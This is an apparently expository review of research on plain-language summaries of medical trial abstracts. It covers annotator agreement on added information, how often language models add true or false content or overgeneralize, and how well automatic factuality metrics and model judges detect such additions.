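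The first sentence, from the summary on obesity surgery, is "Obesity is associated with many health problems and a higher risk of death." It was judged to need external information because the abstract contains neither the health problems nor the risk of death. This is right about death, since the abstract counts deaths in the trials but does not connect obesity with dying earlier. It is less clearly right about health problems, because the abstract mentions "weight associated comorbidities", meaning diseases that tend to accompany excess weight. The verdict implies that a link between two things is external if the abstract doesn't include it, even if every doctor knows about it, and that one such link makes the whole sentence external.

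The second sentence, from Cochrane's summary on drifting eyes, describes how hard it can be "for the person to gain control of the eye" and adds that this can cause distress in social situations. According to the abstract, the condition "can be difficult to control and often causes psychosocial concerns". This sentence was also judged to need external information, for two reasons. The first was that the abstract does not connect control of the eye with the condition. But the condition is the upward drift of an eye, and the abstract describes the eye drifting "of its own accord", so the thing that is difficult to control can only be the eye. The second was that social situations are not the same as psychosocial concerns. This is true, since a person can have such concerns when alone, but it is hard to think of everyday words that come much closer. The implied rule is that a paraphrase must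 cover exactly what the original covers.

In the third case, the summary sentence was "Most participants were middle-aged." One annotator thought it needed external information. The other found a sentence in the abstract that began "Applicability of evidence was limited to middle-aged participants", and the verdict was that it did not. That reading is sensible, but the reader has to infer who took part from a sentence about the patients to whom the evidence applies. Here the annotator could count a statement as supported if it followed naturally from the abstract.

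The fourth sentence, from Cochrane's *Light therapy for prevention of winter depression*, is "In some people, winter blues becomes depression, which seriously affects their daily lives." The annotator who answered no pointed to the abstract's definition of seasonal affective disorder, "a seasonal pattern of recurrent major depressive episodes", which is also in the abstract of *Light therapy for preventing seasonal affective disorder* (2019). The verdict was yes because the abstract does not state a causal relation between winter blues and depression. Strictly, "becomes" describes a progression, not a cause, but the definition doesn't describe a progression either. The rule seems to be that the abstract must state the link itself, even if it mentions the things that the summary connects.

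It is also unclear what "winter blues" means in this sentence. A companion Cochrane review, *Psychological therapies for prevention of winter depression*, has nearly the same sentence, but with "SAD" (seasonal affective disorder) in place of "winter blues". If "winter blues" is only a plain name for the disorder, the disputed sentence says that a form of depression turns into depression, which garbles the definition without adding new information. If "winter blues" means a milder low mood, the sentence adds a claim about how depression develops. A yes-or-no question about external information doesn't show which reading an annotator used.

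The last sentence comes from the plain-language summary of an older Cochrane review, *Continuous distending pressure for respiratory distress in preterm infants*. It describes respiratory distress syndrome, a breathing disorder of newborn babies, as "the most common cause of disease and death" in those "born before 34 weeks' gestation". The abstract describes it as "the single most important cause of morbidity and mortality in preterm infants". The summary sentence was judged to need external information because the abstract does not mention 34 weeks. Doctors usually count a baby as preterm if it is born before 37 weeks, so the summary makes its claim about a narrower group, and what is true of all preterm babies may not be true of the earliest ones. By this rule, a single added detail makes a sentence external even if the rest is a close paraphrase. The published reason does not mention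 that the summary also changes "most important" to "most common".

The summary in the 2020 update, Cochrane's *Continuous positive airways pressure for respiratory distress in preterm infants*, no longer mentions 34 weeks, but it attributes the babies' breathing difficulties to "lung immaturity", which the abstract does not mention. A strict annotator would probably label the new sentence as external too, this time because it adds a cause.

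### Whether the verdicts follow one rule

The two definitions in the instructions amount to a strict standard and a lenient one. The strict standard requires the abstract to state the information or nearly state it, while the lenient one requires only that an ordinary reader would infer it from the abstract. The table applies both standards to the five sentences, and "yes" means the sentence needs external information.

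| Sentence | Published verdict | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity and death | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of the eye | Yes | Yes | No |
| Middle-aged participants | No | Yes | No |
| Winter blues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies before 34 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three sentences have the same answer in both columns. The published verdicts don't completely match either column, because the annotators judged the eye sentence strictly and the sentence about middle-aged participants leniently.

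All five verdicts could be defended by a logical rule that a summary may claim less than the abstract but nothing more specific. "Most participants" is weaker than "limited to middle-aged participants", so it passes. "Distress in social situations" is narrower than "psychosocial concerns", and "before 34 weeks" is narrower than "preterm", so they fail. The rule would be reasonable to adopt, but it was not in the annotators' instructions, and it does not match the first reason given for the eye sentence. It would also make summaries harder to write, because simplifying a vague technical word often means choosing one of its more concrete meanings.

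According to You and Guo, most disagreements arose because annotators differed on whether an explanation added anything new, or because one of them missed the supporting sentence in the abstract. Clearer guidelines and more training examples could help with the first problem. The second calls for more careful reading, and having two annotators already catches some of those mistakes.

### What a kappa of 0.43 means

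Two annotators who answered at random would still agree on many sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. You and Guo report a kappa of 0.43, which they call fair, for the question about external information. Agreement was higher on the role of the sentence (0.60) and on the related sentences in the abstract (0.55).

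Suppose that both annotators answered yes to 44% of sentences, the same share as in the final labels. By chance, they would both say yes to about 19 sentences in 100 (0.44 × 0.44) and both say no to about 31 (0.56 × 0.56), so they would agree on about 51 after rounding. With a kappa of 0.43, they would actually agree on about 72, because (72 − 51) / (100 − 51) is 0.43. They would both say yes to about 30 of those 72 and both say no to about 42.

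That leaves 28 disagreements in every 100 sentences, or roughly 770 in the whole dataset. The five published disputes are a very small sample of these. They show that the standard could shift, but not how often it did.

The 44% figure also depends heavily on how disagreements were resolved. On the same assumption, about 30% of sentences would count as elaborative if both annotators had to say yes, and about 58% if one yes were enough. You and Guo acknowledge that the labels reflect subjective judgments and advise caution in using the classifier they trained on them.

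### Agreement in other studies

Several other groups have published agreement figures for similar tasks, and most are higher than 0.43. The differences are partly due to the formulas. Joseph and colleagues had two medical students independently highlight the added information in 75 summaries. Their sentence-level agreement was 0.65, but this is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that an annotator who guesses would choose each answer equally often. With two possible answers, chance agreement is therefore always 50%, and 0.65 corresponds to raw agreement of about 82%. The estimated 72% for PlainFact would be 0.44 by this formula. The students therefore agreed more often than You and Guo's annotators, and the formula explains little of that gap.

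The students agreed even more about whether the additions were correct, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.86. This figure covers only the 48 passages that both students highlighted. The passages that only one student considered an addition are excluded, and they are likely to include the borderline cases.

The formula matters much more when one answer is rare. Fang and colleagues asked two doctors whether summary sentences were faithful to the source. In a training round of 34 sentences, the doctors agreed on 94%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.48. On average, only two of the 34 were unfaithful, so the doctors would have agreed on most sentences by chance if they had answered "faithful" nearly every time.

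The published numbers are consistent with one doctor marking a single sentence as unfaithful and the other marking that sentence and two more. The doctors would then agree on 32 of 34 sentences (94%), with a kappa of 0.48. Kappa would have been 0 if the first doctor had marked no sentences, and 0.78 if that doctor had also marked one of the other two. Because one answer can change kappa this much, it is very little help in predicting how well the doctors would agree on other summaries. Randolph's formula would give a kappa of 0.88 for the same 94% agreement.

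*PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement, 0.992 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect. Two physicians looked for errors in 40 summaries with 420 sentences, and an alpha this high means they disagreed about three or four sentences at most. They had first practiced on 32 summaries in two rounds, meeting after each round to settle how to use the labels, which probably helped a great deal.

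Salvi and colleagues also gave the physicians a different task, which was to look for 11 types of error, including wrong definitions, wrong background information, missing results and language unsuited to the reader. A correct definition is not an error on this list, so the physicians did not have to decide whether the abstract implied it. Most of the disputes in You and Guo's study were about sentences of this kind, which a physician might well accept as true.

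| Study | What the annotators judged | Number of items | Published agreement | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and Guo | Whether a sentence needs external information | 2,740 sentences | 0.43 (Cohen) | About 72%, estimated |
| Joseph and colleagues | Whether a sentence contains an addition | Sentences of 75 summaries | 0.65 (Randolph) | About 82%, estimated |
| Joseph and colleagues | Whether an addition is correct | 48 passages | 0.86 (Randolph) | About 93%, estimated |
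| Fang and colleagues | Whether a sentence is faithful | 34 sentences | 0.48 (Cohen) | 94% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which errors a sentence contains | 420 sentences | 0.99 (Krippendorff) | Over 99%, estimated |

Even the raw agreement column can't be used to rank the annotators, because the texts also differed. Guo and You used summaries by review authors, while the other three groups used summaries drafted by language models. The doctors in Fang and colleagues' study could also look for support beyond the abstract.

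### Judging an addition by its importance

In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) have annotators judge whether new information matters for the purpose of the simplification. They do not treat new information as a fault in itself.

They break a text into facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "amlodipine – lowers – blood pressure". They then compare three sets: the facts in the source, the facts in the simplified text, and the facts that are important for the intended readers. They call a new fact a "clarification" if it is important, and count it as an error, "out-of-scope generation", only if it is unimportant. In their example of this error, a sentence about research on self-driving vehicles continues with a remark about KITT, the talking car from a television series.

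Importance depends on the reader. A technical detail may be unnecessary in a text for language learners but essential in one meant to help a non-expert understand the science. The same added sentence can therefore be an error in one summary and a clarification in another, which could not happen with You and Guo's question.

This is appealing for plain-language summaries. The sentence about obesity and death tells a patient why anyone would consider surgery, so it would probably count as a clarification. The detail about 34 weeks is harder to classify because it may matter a great deal to the parents of a baby born at 35 weeks but little to most readers.

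The written scheme is imprecise in places. Vendeville and colleagues describe out-of-scope facts as new, but their formula excludes only the source's important facts, not all the facts in the source. An unimportant detail copied from the abstract would therefore count as out of scope. Their guide for annotators also lists "more information" about the source document as a form of out-of-scope generation. An annotator who took that literally would mark a helpful definition as an error.

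A more serious difficulty is that annotators must know an addition is correct before calling it a clarification, and deciding that it is important does not show that it is true. False additions have their own category if they contradict general knowledge, but annotators used it in only 23 of 2,659 annotations (0.9%), compared with 418 (15.7%) for out-of-scope generation. The sentences came from abstracts in several fields, including medicine and telecommunications, and the annotators included master's students in translation and technical writing. Students without medical training might not recognize a false medical claim.

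Annotators can also excuse a misleading addition because it is important. The sentence saying that amlodipine lowers the risk of stroke is true and explains why blood pressure matters, so it would pass as a clarification, even though a reader could mistake it for a result of the invented trial. Annotators using You and Guo's question would flag this sentence, but they would flag a harmless definition just as readily.

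Asking about importance does not make the annotators' work easier either. Vendeville and colleagues had five people label the same 104 items and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.26 for the group of errors that includes out-of-scope generation, and all five gave the same answer for only a quarter of the items. That group also includes overgeneralizing and leaving out important content, so the figure does not measure agreement about additions alone. Kappa was 0.02 for errors of information, which include false facts and contradictions of the source. Some items appeared twice, and only two of the five annotators answered all of them the same way both times.

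## How often models add information and how much of it is wrong

Fang and colleagues published rates of unsupported content for the same collection of summaries that ranged from 3% of one model's sentences to 72% of one model's summaries, where a summary counted if it had at least one sentence the source did not support. Other researchers count individual additions or rate accuracy on a scale, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

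Most of the studies used models from 2022 to 2024, which companies have since replaced, so the rates they found may be a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

### Counting summaries and counting sentences

Joseph and colleagues gave 115 abstracts of randomized trials to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, which produced 345 summaries. Two fifth-year medical students judged the additions. In the 75 summaries that both annotated, an addition counted as false if either student rejected it.

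| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False additions | 8 | 53 | 57 |
| Summaries with at least one | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 171 | 163 | 116 |
| False additions per 1,000 tokens | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Overlap with the abstract's wording (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Reading level compared with the abstract | 0.6 grades harder | 2.9 grades easier | 2.9 grades easier |

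The rates per 1,000 tokens are calculated from the published counts and average lengths. Llama-2 looks worse by these rates than by the percentages because its summaries were the shortest and so had the least room for false additions.

Nearly a third of GPT-4's summaries (36 of 115, or 31.3%) contained at least one false addition. The paper's table of results defines the 31.3% this way, but its text describes the figure as the share of all additions that were false. The table must be right, because GPT-4 made 53 false additions, and 53 is not 31.3% of any whole number (it is 31.4% of 169 and 31.2% of 170). The share of GPT-4's additions that were false is unknown, because the table has no total for true and false additions together.

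"False" also covers bad advice here, such as the suggestion of morphine for granny or grandpa.

Fang and colleagues had seven models each summarize the same 25 PubMed articles, which produced 175 summaries with 1,445 sentences. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5, Llama-3 and Flan-T5, plus versions of Llama-3 and Flan-T5 further trained on lay summaries from the PLOS journals. Two doctors compared each sentence with the source, which included the article's abstract and first section. They also flagged sentences that were unfaithful to the source but medically true.

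About 11% of sentences across all seven models were unfaithful, ranging from 3% to 17% depending on the model. The share of summaries with at least one unfaithful sentence ranged from 16% to 72% by model. These per-summary figures are rough because each model wrote only 25 summaries. The highest, 72%, is 18 of 25 summaries, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 86%.

The rates for summaries are so much higher because small risks add up. Suppose each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, independently of the others. The probability that a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one error is then:

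1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of sentences contain an error and errors occur independently, 37% of nine-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Nine sentences is about the average length of GPT-4's summaries in this study. The Cochrane summaries that You and Guo collected average almost 14 sentences, and at the same rate, about half of summaries that long would contain an error. To keep the share of nine-sentence summaries with an error below 5%, a model would have to make an error in fewer than one sentence in 170.

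A model that misunderstands a trial may get several sentences wrong, so errors are not always independent. The counts from Joseph and colleagues allow a rough check. If GPT-4's 53 false additions had fallen at random among its 115 summaries, about 43 summaries would have contained at least one, but only 36 did. For Llama-2, the expected number was 45 and the actual number 44. The additions were therefore slightly clustered for GPT-4 and hardly at all for Llama-2, so the simple formula is approximately right.

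A patient usually reads one summary about a treatment, so the rate per summary is closer to the risk a reader faces. But it is a poor way to compare models that write at different lengths, because a longer summary has more sentences that could be wrong.

### How much of the added information is true

Most of the unsupported content that Fang and colleagues found was true. Sentences that were both unsupported and false made up less than 5% of each model's output, but at least two of each model's 25 summaries (8%) contained such a sentence.

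Flan-T5 and its retrained version were exceptions because they added little true information. Fang and colleagues suggest that these models took more of their text directly from the article, which leaves less room for additions of any kind.

The choice of source also affects what share of the additions is false. The first section of a paper usually gives background on the disease, so if the summaries had been compared with the abstract alone, more true statements would probably have counted as additions, and false ones would have been a smaller share of the total.

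A smaller analysis found the opposite balance. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, had GPT-3 rewrite material from ten research papers that were popular on Reddit. The topics ranged from public policy to nanotechnology, so most of the material was probably not medical. For each paper, the model worked from sentences that a science writer had picked to answer five questions about the study. August and colleagues chose a simple version and a more complex version of the result, which gave 120 short texts, each a title or the answer to one question. One of the researchers checked them all.

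| Problem | Pieces of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect addition | 9 (7.5%) | Babies had fewer health problems if their mothers ate nuts in pregnancy, though the study did not look at health problems |
| Correct addition | 3 (2.5%) | Feeling pain is important because it helps us avoid getting hurt again |
| Reversed finding | 5 (4.2%) | Time spent on video games can increase aggression, though the study found that it did not |

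Nine of the 12 additions were wrong, compared with a minority in the study by Fang and colleagues, possibly because GPT-3 was an older model. The checker may also have accepted simple explanations without recording them as additions, which would explain why there were only three correct ones in 120 texts for lay readers. With only 12 additions, the true share of wrong additions could be from about half to nine in ten.

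The paper gives a total of 22 pieces with unsupported or reversed content, but its three categories add up to 17. The smaller number is more credible because August and colleagues say elsewhere that 14 pieces contained incorrect information, which matches the nine incorrect additions and five reversals. The counts combine the simple and complex versions, so they do not show whether simpler text contained more errors.

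August and colleagues later repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5 and found no incorrect statements. They had also changed the method, having the model rewrite one sentence at a time with instructions to explain details instead of removing them. The improvement could therefore come from the newer model, the new method or both. The simplest versions averaged about 1,000 words, compared with 483 for the text they were based on.

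### Explanations written by models and by people

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares error rates for models with those for human writers, which makes the models' rates easier to interpret. PLABA was a shared task at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 2023 and 2024, in which research teams submitted systems that rewrite medical abstracts sentence by sentence.

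In 2023, hired raters scored rewrites of 40 abstracts. Among other things, they judged whether the replacements and explanations for technical terms were accurate, which is close to judging whether added definitions are correct. They gave scores of −1, 0 or 1, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100.

Raters' scores suggest that a system based on GPT-3.5 explained terms about as accurately as human writers did. The system scored 96.9 for the accuracy of its terms, while the four sets of human rewrites averaged 95.8 and ranged from 92.9 to 98.7. The raters also judged faithfulness to the abstract for three important sentences per abstract. The system scored 96.6 and people averaged 96.3.

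A score of 95 could mean that 5% of sentences were wrong and the rest right, or that 10% were partly wrong, so these scores can't be read as percentages of correct sentences. The scores also depend on the rater. A different group scored the same system a few months earlier and gave its terms only 91.2. The difference between the two groups' scores is several times larger than the gap between the system and the human average.

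In 2024, some teams also submitted systems that only replaced or explained single terms. Raters scored the accuracy of the results between 80.6 and 95.6. The highest score went to a system that used GPT-3.5, while one that used Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.6. Not every language model of the time, therefore, could be relied on to produce a correct definition.

High averages can also hide rare but serious failures. The GPT-3.5 system that did as well as people once invented a passage, including numerical results. Its instructions contained pairs of original and simplified sentences, and it was supposed to simplify the next sentence. After doing so, it apparently continued the pattern and made up another pair. It had not received the rest of the abstract, so it wrote text that only resembled a continuation.

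Falcon, a smaller model the organisers also tested, repeatedly mentioned 100 eyes in its version of an abstract that did not contain this number. Ondov and colleagues describe these cases as examples and did not search all the output for others, so their frequency is unknown.

Salvi and colleagues could have supplied better figures. Their two physicians corrected 2,000 summaries that GPT-4 had drafted from 500 abstracts, with one version of each for lay readers and three for more expert readers. They labeled errors as they went, and the 11 types in their scheme include several kinds of false addition:

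- **Incorrect definition:** a wrong explanation of diabetes or of what insulin does.
- **Incorrect synonym:** "painkillers" for anti-inflammatory drugs.
- **Incorrect background:** a rare disorder described as common.
- **Jumping to conclusions:** "proven cure" where the abstract says "may help".
- **Hallucination:** a drug or disease that has nothing to do with the study.

Salvi and colleagues published the corrected summaries but no counts for these categories, so it is unclear whether the false additions were mostly bad definitions or mostly exaggerated results, which matter to patients in different ways. Readers later gave the lay versions an average of 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, but physicians had already corrected the text.

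### The trade-off between rewording and accuracy

Alpaca made the fewest false additions in the study by Joseph and colleagues, mainly by copying. Its summaries shared about three times as much wording with the abstracts as those of the other two models did, and they were slightly harder to read than the abstracts themselves. Deleting half the sentences and repeating the rest is unlikely to introduce false statements, but it does little for a reader who could not understand the original. Alpaca also had the best average rating for how accurately it described the trial's population, intervention, comparator, outcome and results (3.5 out of 4, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4 and 3.0 for Llama-2).

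For each of their 175 summaries, Fang and colleagues compared the share of word sequences that did not occur in the article with the share of unfaithful sentences. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for false unsupported sentences, and between 0.37 and 0.43 for true ones.

Summaries with more new wording tended to contain more additions, but the link was stronger for true additions than for false ones. A correlation of 0.24 is weak and means that rewording accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the rankings, so most of the difference in how many false sentences summaries contain has other causes. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the models, since some reworded more than others.

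Comparing summaries from the same model avoids this problem. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared two GPT-3 summaries of each of 100 trial reports, one technical and one in plain language. The reports were published after the model's release, so they could not have been in its training data. Three people with medical training checked the summaries for errors and omissions.

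The plain-language versions contained slightly more errors than the technical ones, but fewer omissions. Most of the errors in both were minor. This is good evidence for a trade-off because both versions used the same model and the same trials, but the effect was small. In over 70% of GPT-3's summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched the input, and this copying may have reduced the number of errors.

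Shaib and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 simplified single trial reports with reasonable accuracy. A year later, Joseph and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, were less optimistic about newer models. They asked annotators to highlight every addition and judge it separately, which may have revealed more false statements.

Results from PLABA suggest that the cost of simple language depends on the model. In 2024, raters scored 19 systems on 400 abstracts, again on a scale from 0 to 100. Five of the systems were:

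| Model | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on Cochrane plain-language summaries | 97.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o, trained on examples from PLABA | 95.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, with written guidelines | 94.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted repeatedly until the output was satisfactory | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with default settings | 74.4 | 70.4 |

The first four rows show a small trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. From BART to the simplest GPT-4o system, simplicity rises by 43 points and accuracy falls by less than five. Llama 3.1 was less accurate and less simple than the GPT-4o systems, so simpler language does not explain its errors. Across all systems and abstracts, Ondov and colleagues found no strong correlation between accuracy and simplicity.

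The PLABA results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. PLABA's raters scored how accurately a sentence reflected the source and had no reason to penalize a correct definition. Fang and colleagues counted such a definition as unfaithful if the article did not contain it. Since rewording is more closely linked to true additions than to false ones, a measure that counts both will show a steeper trade-off than one that mainly penalizes mistakes.

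### Conclusions that go beyond the study

A summary can mislead by presenting a result from one group of patients as a general truth, even if it contains no added fact that an annotator could highlight. Peters and Chin-Yee measured such overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some models also summarized 100 full articles. None of the models was asked to use plain language.

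Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of general conclusion:

- **No quantity:** "Parental warmth is protective", which seems to apply to all parents and children.
- **Present tense:** a result that holds now, where the study reported what happened in its sample.
- **Advice:** a recommendation to use a treatment, where the study only described its effect.

They then counted how many originals and summaries contained at least one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. The number rose to 65 when ChatGPT-4o summarized the same abstracts after a simple request, and to 80 when it was asked to avoid inaccuracies. Anthropic's models did much better, and none of the three versions of Claude differed significantly from the original abstracts.

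Newer models were often worse than older ones. Compared with the abstracts, the odds of a general conclusion were about 2.6 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, about nine times as high in those by ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high in those by Llama 3.3. The odds were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was set to 0 (the least random setting) rather than 0.7.

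Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, so the percentages differ by a smaller factor. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, about 68% of the models' would have.

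These figures show that models often remove the limits on a finding, but they do not measure how often this makes a summary wrong. In the invented trial of amlodipine, "Blood pressure fell more in people who took amlodipine" is a restricted conclusion, while "Amlodipine lowers blood pressure" is a general one. A summary that replaced the first with the second would count as overgeneralizing, even though the second is true and many patients would find it more useful. Peters and Chin-Yee chose not to judge whether the wider claims were justified.

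Shaib and colleagues found a related problem when they asked GPT-3 to combine several trials. For each of 50 Cochrane reviews, they had the model summarize the abstracts of the trials and then asked it what the evidence showed. The individual summaries supported most of its answers, but over half of the answers disagreed with the review's conclusion. GPT-3 reported a benefit from treatment in most cases, while the human reviewers may have been more cautious. An answer can therefore be faithful to each text the model received and still misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

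### Evidence on newer models

No 2026 study found so far counts the true and false additions that the newest models make when they summarize trial abstracts in plain language. Williams's study is the closest, but its summaries were based on registry records. Chan and colleagues report factuality scores for GPT-5.2 as part of their research on readers.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) examined a related task, extracting evidence from papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely hallucinated, while the smaller models GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so more often. Extracting evidence under tight instructions leaves less room for additions than explaining a trial to a lay reader does.

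In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), researchers had five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi) write an abstract for the paper itself, which was unpublished and so could not have been in their training data. The researchers checked each claim against the paper and cataloged the errors. This is only one paper, and not a medical one, but it shows that recent models still make mistakes when they condense a text they have been given.

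In *ctELM* (2026), two physicians rated 60 plain-language summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o mini wrote 20, experts wrote 20, and the other 20 were ones that PLABA's raters had scored lowest. The median scores for GPT-4o mini and the experts did not differ significantly, but 20 summaries per group are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The physicians also rated overall quality, which does not measure how many additions a summary contains.

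Extrapolating from the older trends is also unsafe, because August and colleagues found fewer errors with a newer model, while Peters and Chin-Yee found more overgeneralization. Newer models may well define medical terms more reliably but still turn a result from one trial into a statement about all patients.

A useful measurement would also need more summaries than most of these studies had. If a current model wrote 25 summaries with no false additions, its true rate of summaries with false additions could still be as high as 11%, based on the usual 95% confidence limit. The limit would fall to 3% after 100 such summaries and to 1% after about 300.

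## How software checks claims that are not in the abstract

Checking additions by hand is slow and expensive. For Fang and colleagues, two doctors annotated 1,445 sentences, which took about 110 hours and cost about $5,500. Software is much faster, but most of it compares the summary with its source, which suits restatements better than additions because an addition has no counterpart in the source.

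### Entailment and question answering

One text entails another if someone who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. Developers of entailment metrics train a model on pairs of sentences that people have labeled as entailing, contradicting or neutral. The model then estimates how well the source supports each part of a summary. SummaC, for example, scores pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results. DAE scores the grammatical links between words, and Joseph and colleagues used the lowest link score as the score for the whole summary. AlignScore, a related metric, matches each summary sentence with the source passage that best supports it, then averages the scores.

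Question-answering metrics, such as QAFactEval and QuestEval, generate questions from the summary and check whether the abstract gives matching answers. For the summary sentence "Blood pressure fell more in people who took amlodipine", the software might pick out "blood pressure" and generate the question "What fell more in people who took amlodipine?" It then looks for an answer in the abstract. If it finds "systolic blood pressure", the two answers nearly match and the sentence scores well.

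Entailment models and question-answering metrics don't separate true additions from false ones. Suppose a summary of the hypothetical amlodipine trial contains a definition, "A placebo is a pill with no medicine in it", and a made-up outcome, "People who took amlodipine slept better." The abstract neither entails nor contradicts either sentence, so an entailment model should label both neutral. A question-answering metric would search the abstract for the answers "medicine" and "sleep", find neither, and give both sentences a low score.

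A false claim can even score better than the definition. To check "Eight weeks of amlodipine cures high blood pressure for good", the software might generate the question "What does amlodipine cure?" The trial cured nobody, but the abstract contains the phrase "high blood pressure", so the answers from the summary and the abstract match.

The researchers You and Guo tested how five metrics respond to additions, using summaries collected by Joseph and colleagues. They took 88 summaries whose additions were all true, deleted the sentences containing additions one at a time, and scored the remaining text. They expected a good metric's score to stay the same, because they had removed nothing false. Scores rose by 6.0% on QAFactEval, 4.9% on AlignScore and 1.9% on SummaC, but fell on QuestEval and DAE. In 60 other summaries, which had both true and false additions, they deleted only the sentences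 with false ones, and the same three scores rose again.

These metrics measure faithfulness, and a summary is more faithful without its additions, so the rise in the 88 summaries is not really a malfunction. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it as a measure of truth, because deleting a correct definition then looks like an improvement. The pilot's deletions were also somewhat imprecise. Deleting GPT-4's explanation of whiplash, for example, meant deleting the whole sentence about what the trial tested, so some of the changes in score may come from losing text that restated the abstract.

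### Metrics and model judges against experts

Researchers also use language models as judges, prompting them to rate a summary or label its sentences. Joseph and colleagues compared four metrics and several judges with their medical students' ratings of the PICO elements and results. The Spearman correlation with the average rating was 0.41 for QAFactEval and QuestEval, 0.35 for AlignScore and 0.22 for DAE. GPT-4 reached 0.62, or 0.63 when it extracted the elements of the trial before rating them. The smaller models Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral reached 0.12 at most.

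GPT-4 often gave high ratings to poor summaries when it worked without the extraction step. Some of its written reasons ignored critical errors.

The metrics did better at ranking the three models that wrote the summaries. On QAFactEval, which runs from 1 to 5, Alpaca's summaries averaged 3.7, GPT-4's 2.0 and Llama-2's 1.9. The students ranked the models in the same order but scored them much closer together. The metrics' scores partly reflected the copying in Alpaca's summaries, which raises scores on a metric based on matching answers.

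None of these correlations is about additions. Joseph and colleagues left automatic checks of added information to future work because such checks require outside sources.

Fang and colleagues compared software with the doctors in their study, sentence by sentence. The doctors had marked about 11% of sentences as unfaithful, including true statements that the article did not support. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. The judges' figures are for prompts that asked only for a label.

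| Checker | Flagged per 100 sentences | Correctly flagged | Missed | Cohen's kappa with the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 97 | 11 | 0 | 0.01 |
| QAFactEval | 61 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| SummaC | 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.13 |
| AlignScore | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.04 |

Claude 3's judgments matched the doctors' on 89% of sentences, no better than a checker that flagged nothing. QAFactEval flagged nearly all the unsupported claims, but an editor using it would have had to read 51 false alarms to find 10 real cases.

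Fang and colleagues suggest that the older metrics do not incorporate medical knowledge. Question-answering metrics use software that mostly picks out names of people and places as answers, but the important words in a medical summary are the names of diseases, drugs and species.

Plain language also makes the evidence harder to find. Fang and colleagues tested whether software could find the sentences in the article that the doctors had highlighted as support. A simple search for matching words found 90% of them when the summary stayed close to the article's wording, but 41% when the summary used mostly new wording. GPT-4's rate fell less, from 85% to 72%. Some models wrongly returned the summary's own sentence as evidence from the article.

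### PlainQAFact step by step

You and Guo designed PlainQAFact to check additions against medical references, and restatements against the abstract. It scores a summary in seven steps:

1. **Classify.** The software splits the summary into sentences. A small model trained on the labels in PlainFact then sorts them into source simplifications and elaborative explanations.
2. **Extract answers.** Llama 3.1, a language model with openly available weights, lists the important words and phrases in each sentence.
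3. **Generate questions.** Another model writes questions that have those phrases as answers.
4. **Filter.** A third model discards questions that the summary itself cannot answer.
5. **Retrieve.** For explanations only, a medical search tool finds the three most relevant passages in 18 medical textbooks and 9,330 articles from StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians.
6. **Answer.** A question-answering model copies an answer out of the abstract, or out of the abstract and the retrieved passages if the sentence is an explanation.
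7. **Compare.** BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compares this answer with the phrase from the summary.

The classifier labeled 77% of test sentences correctly. Labeling every sentence a "simplification" would be correct for about 56%, the share of simplifications in PlainFact. A much higher score may not be realistic, because the annotators often disagreed.

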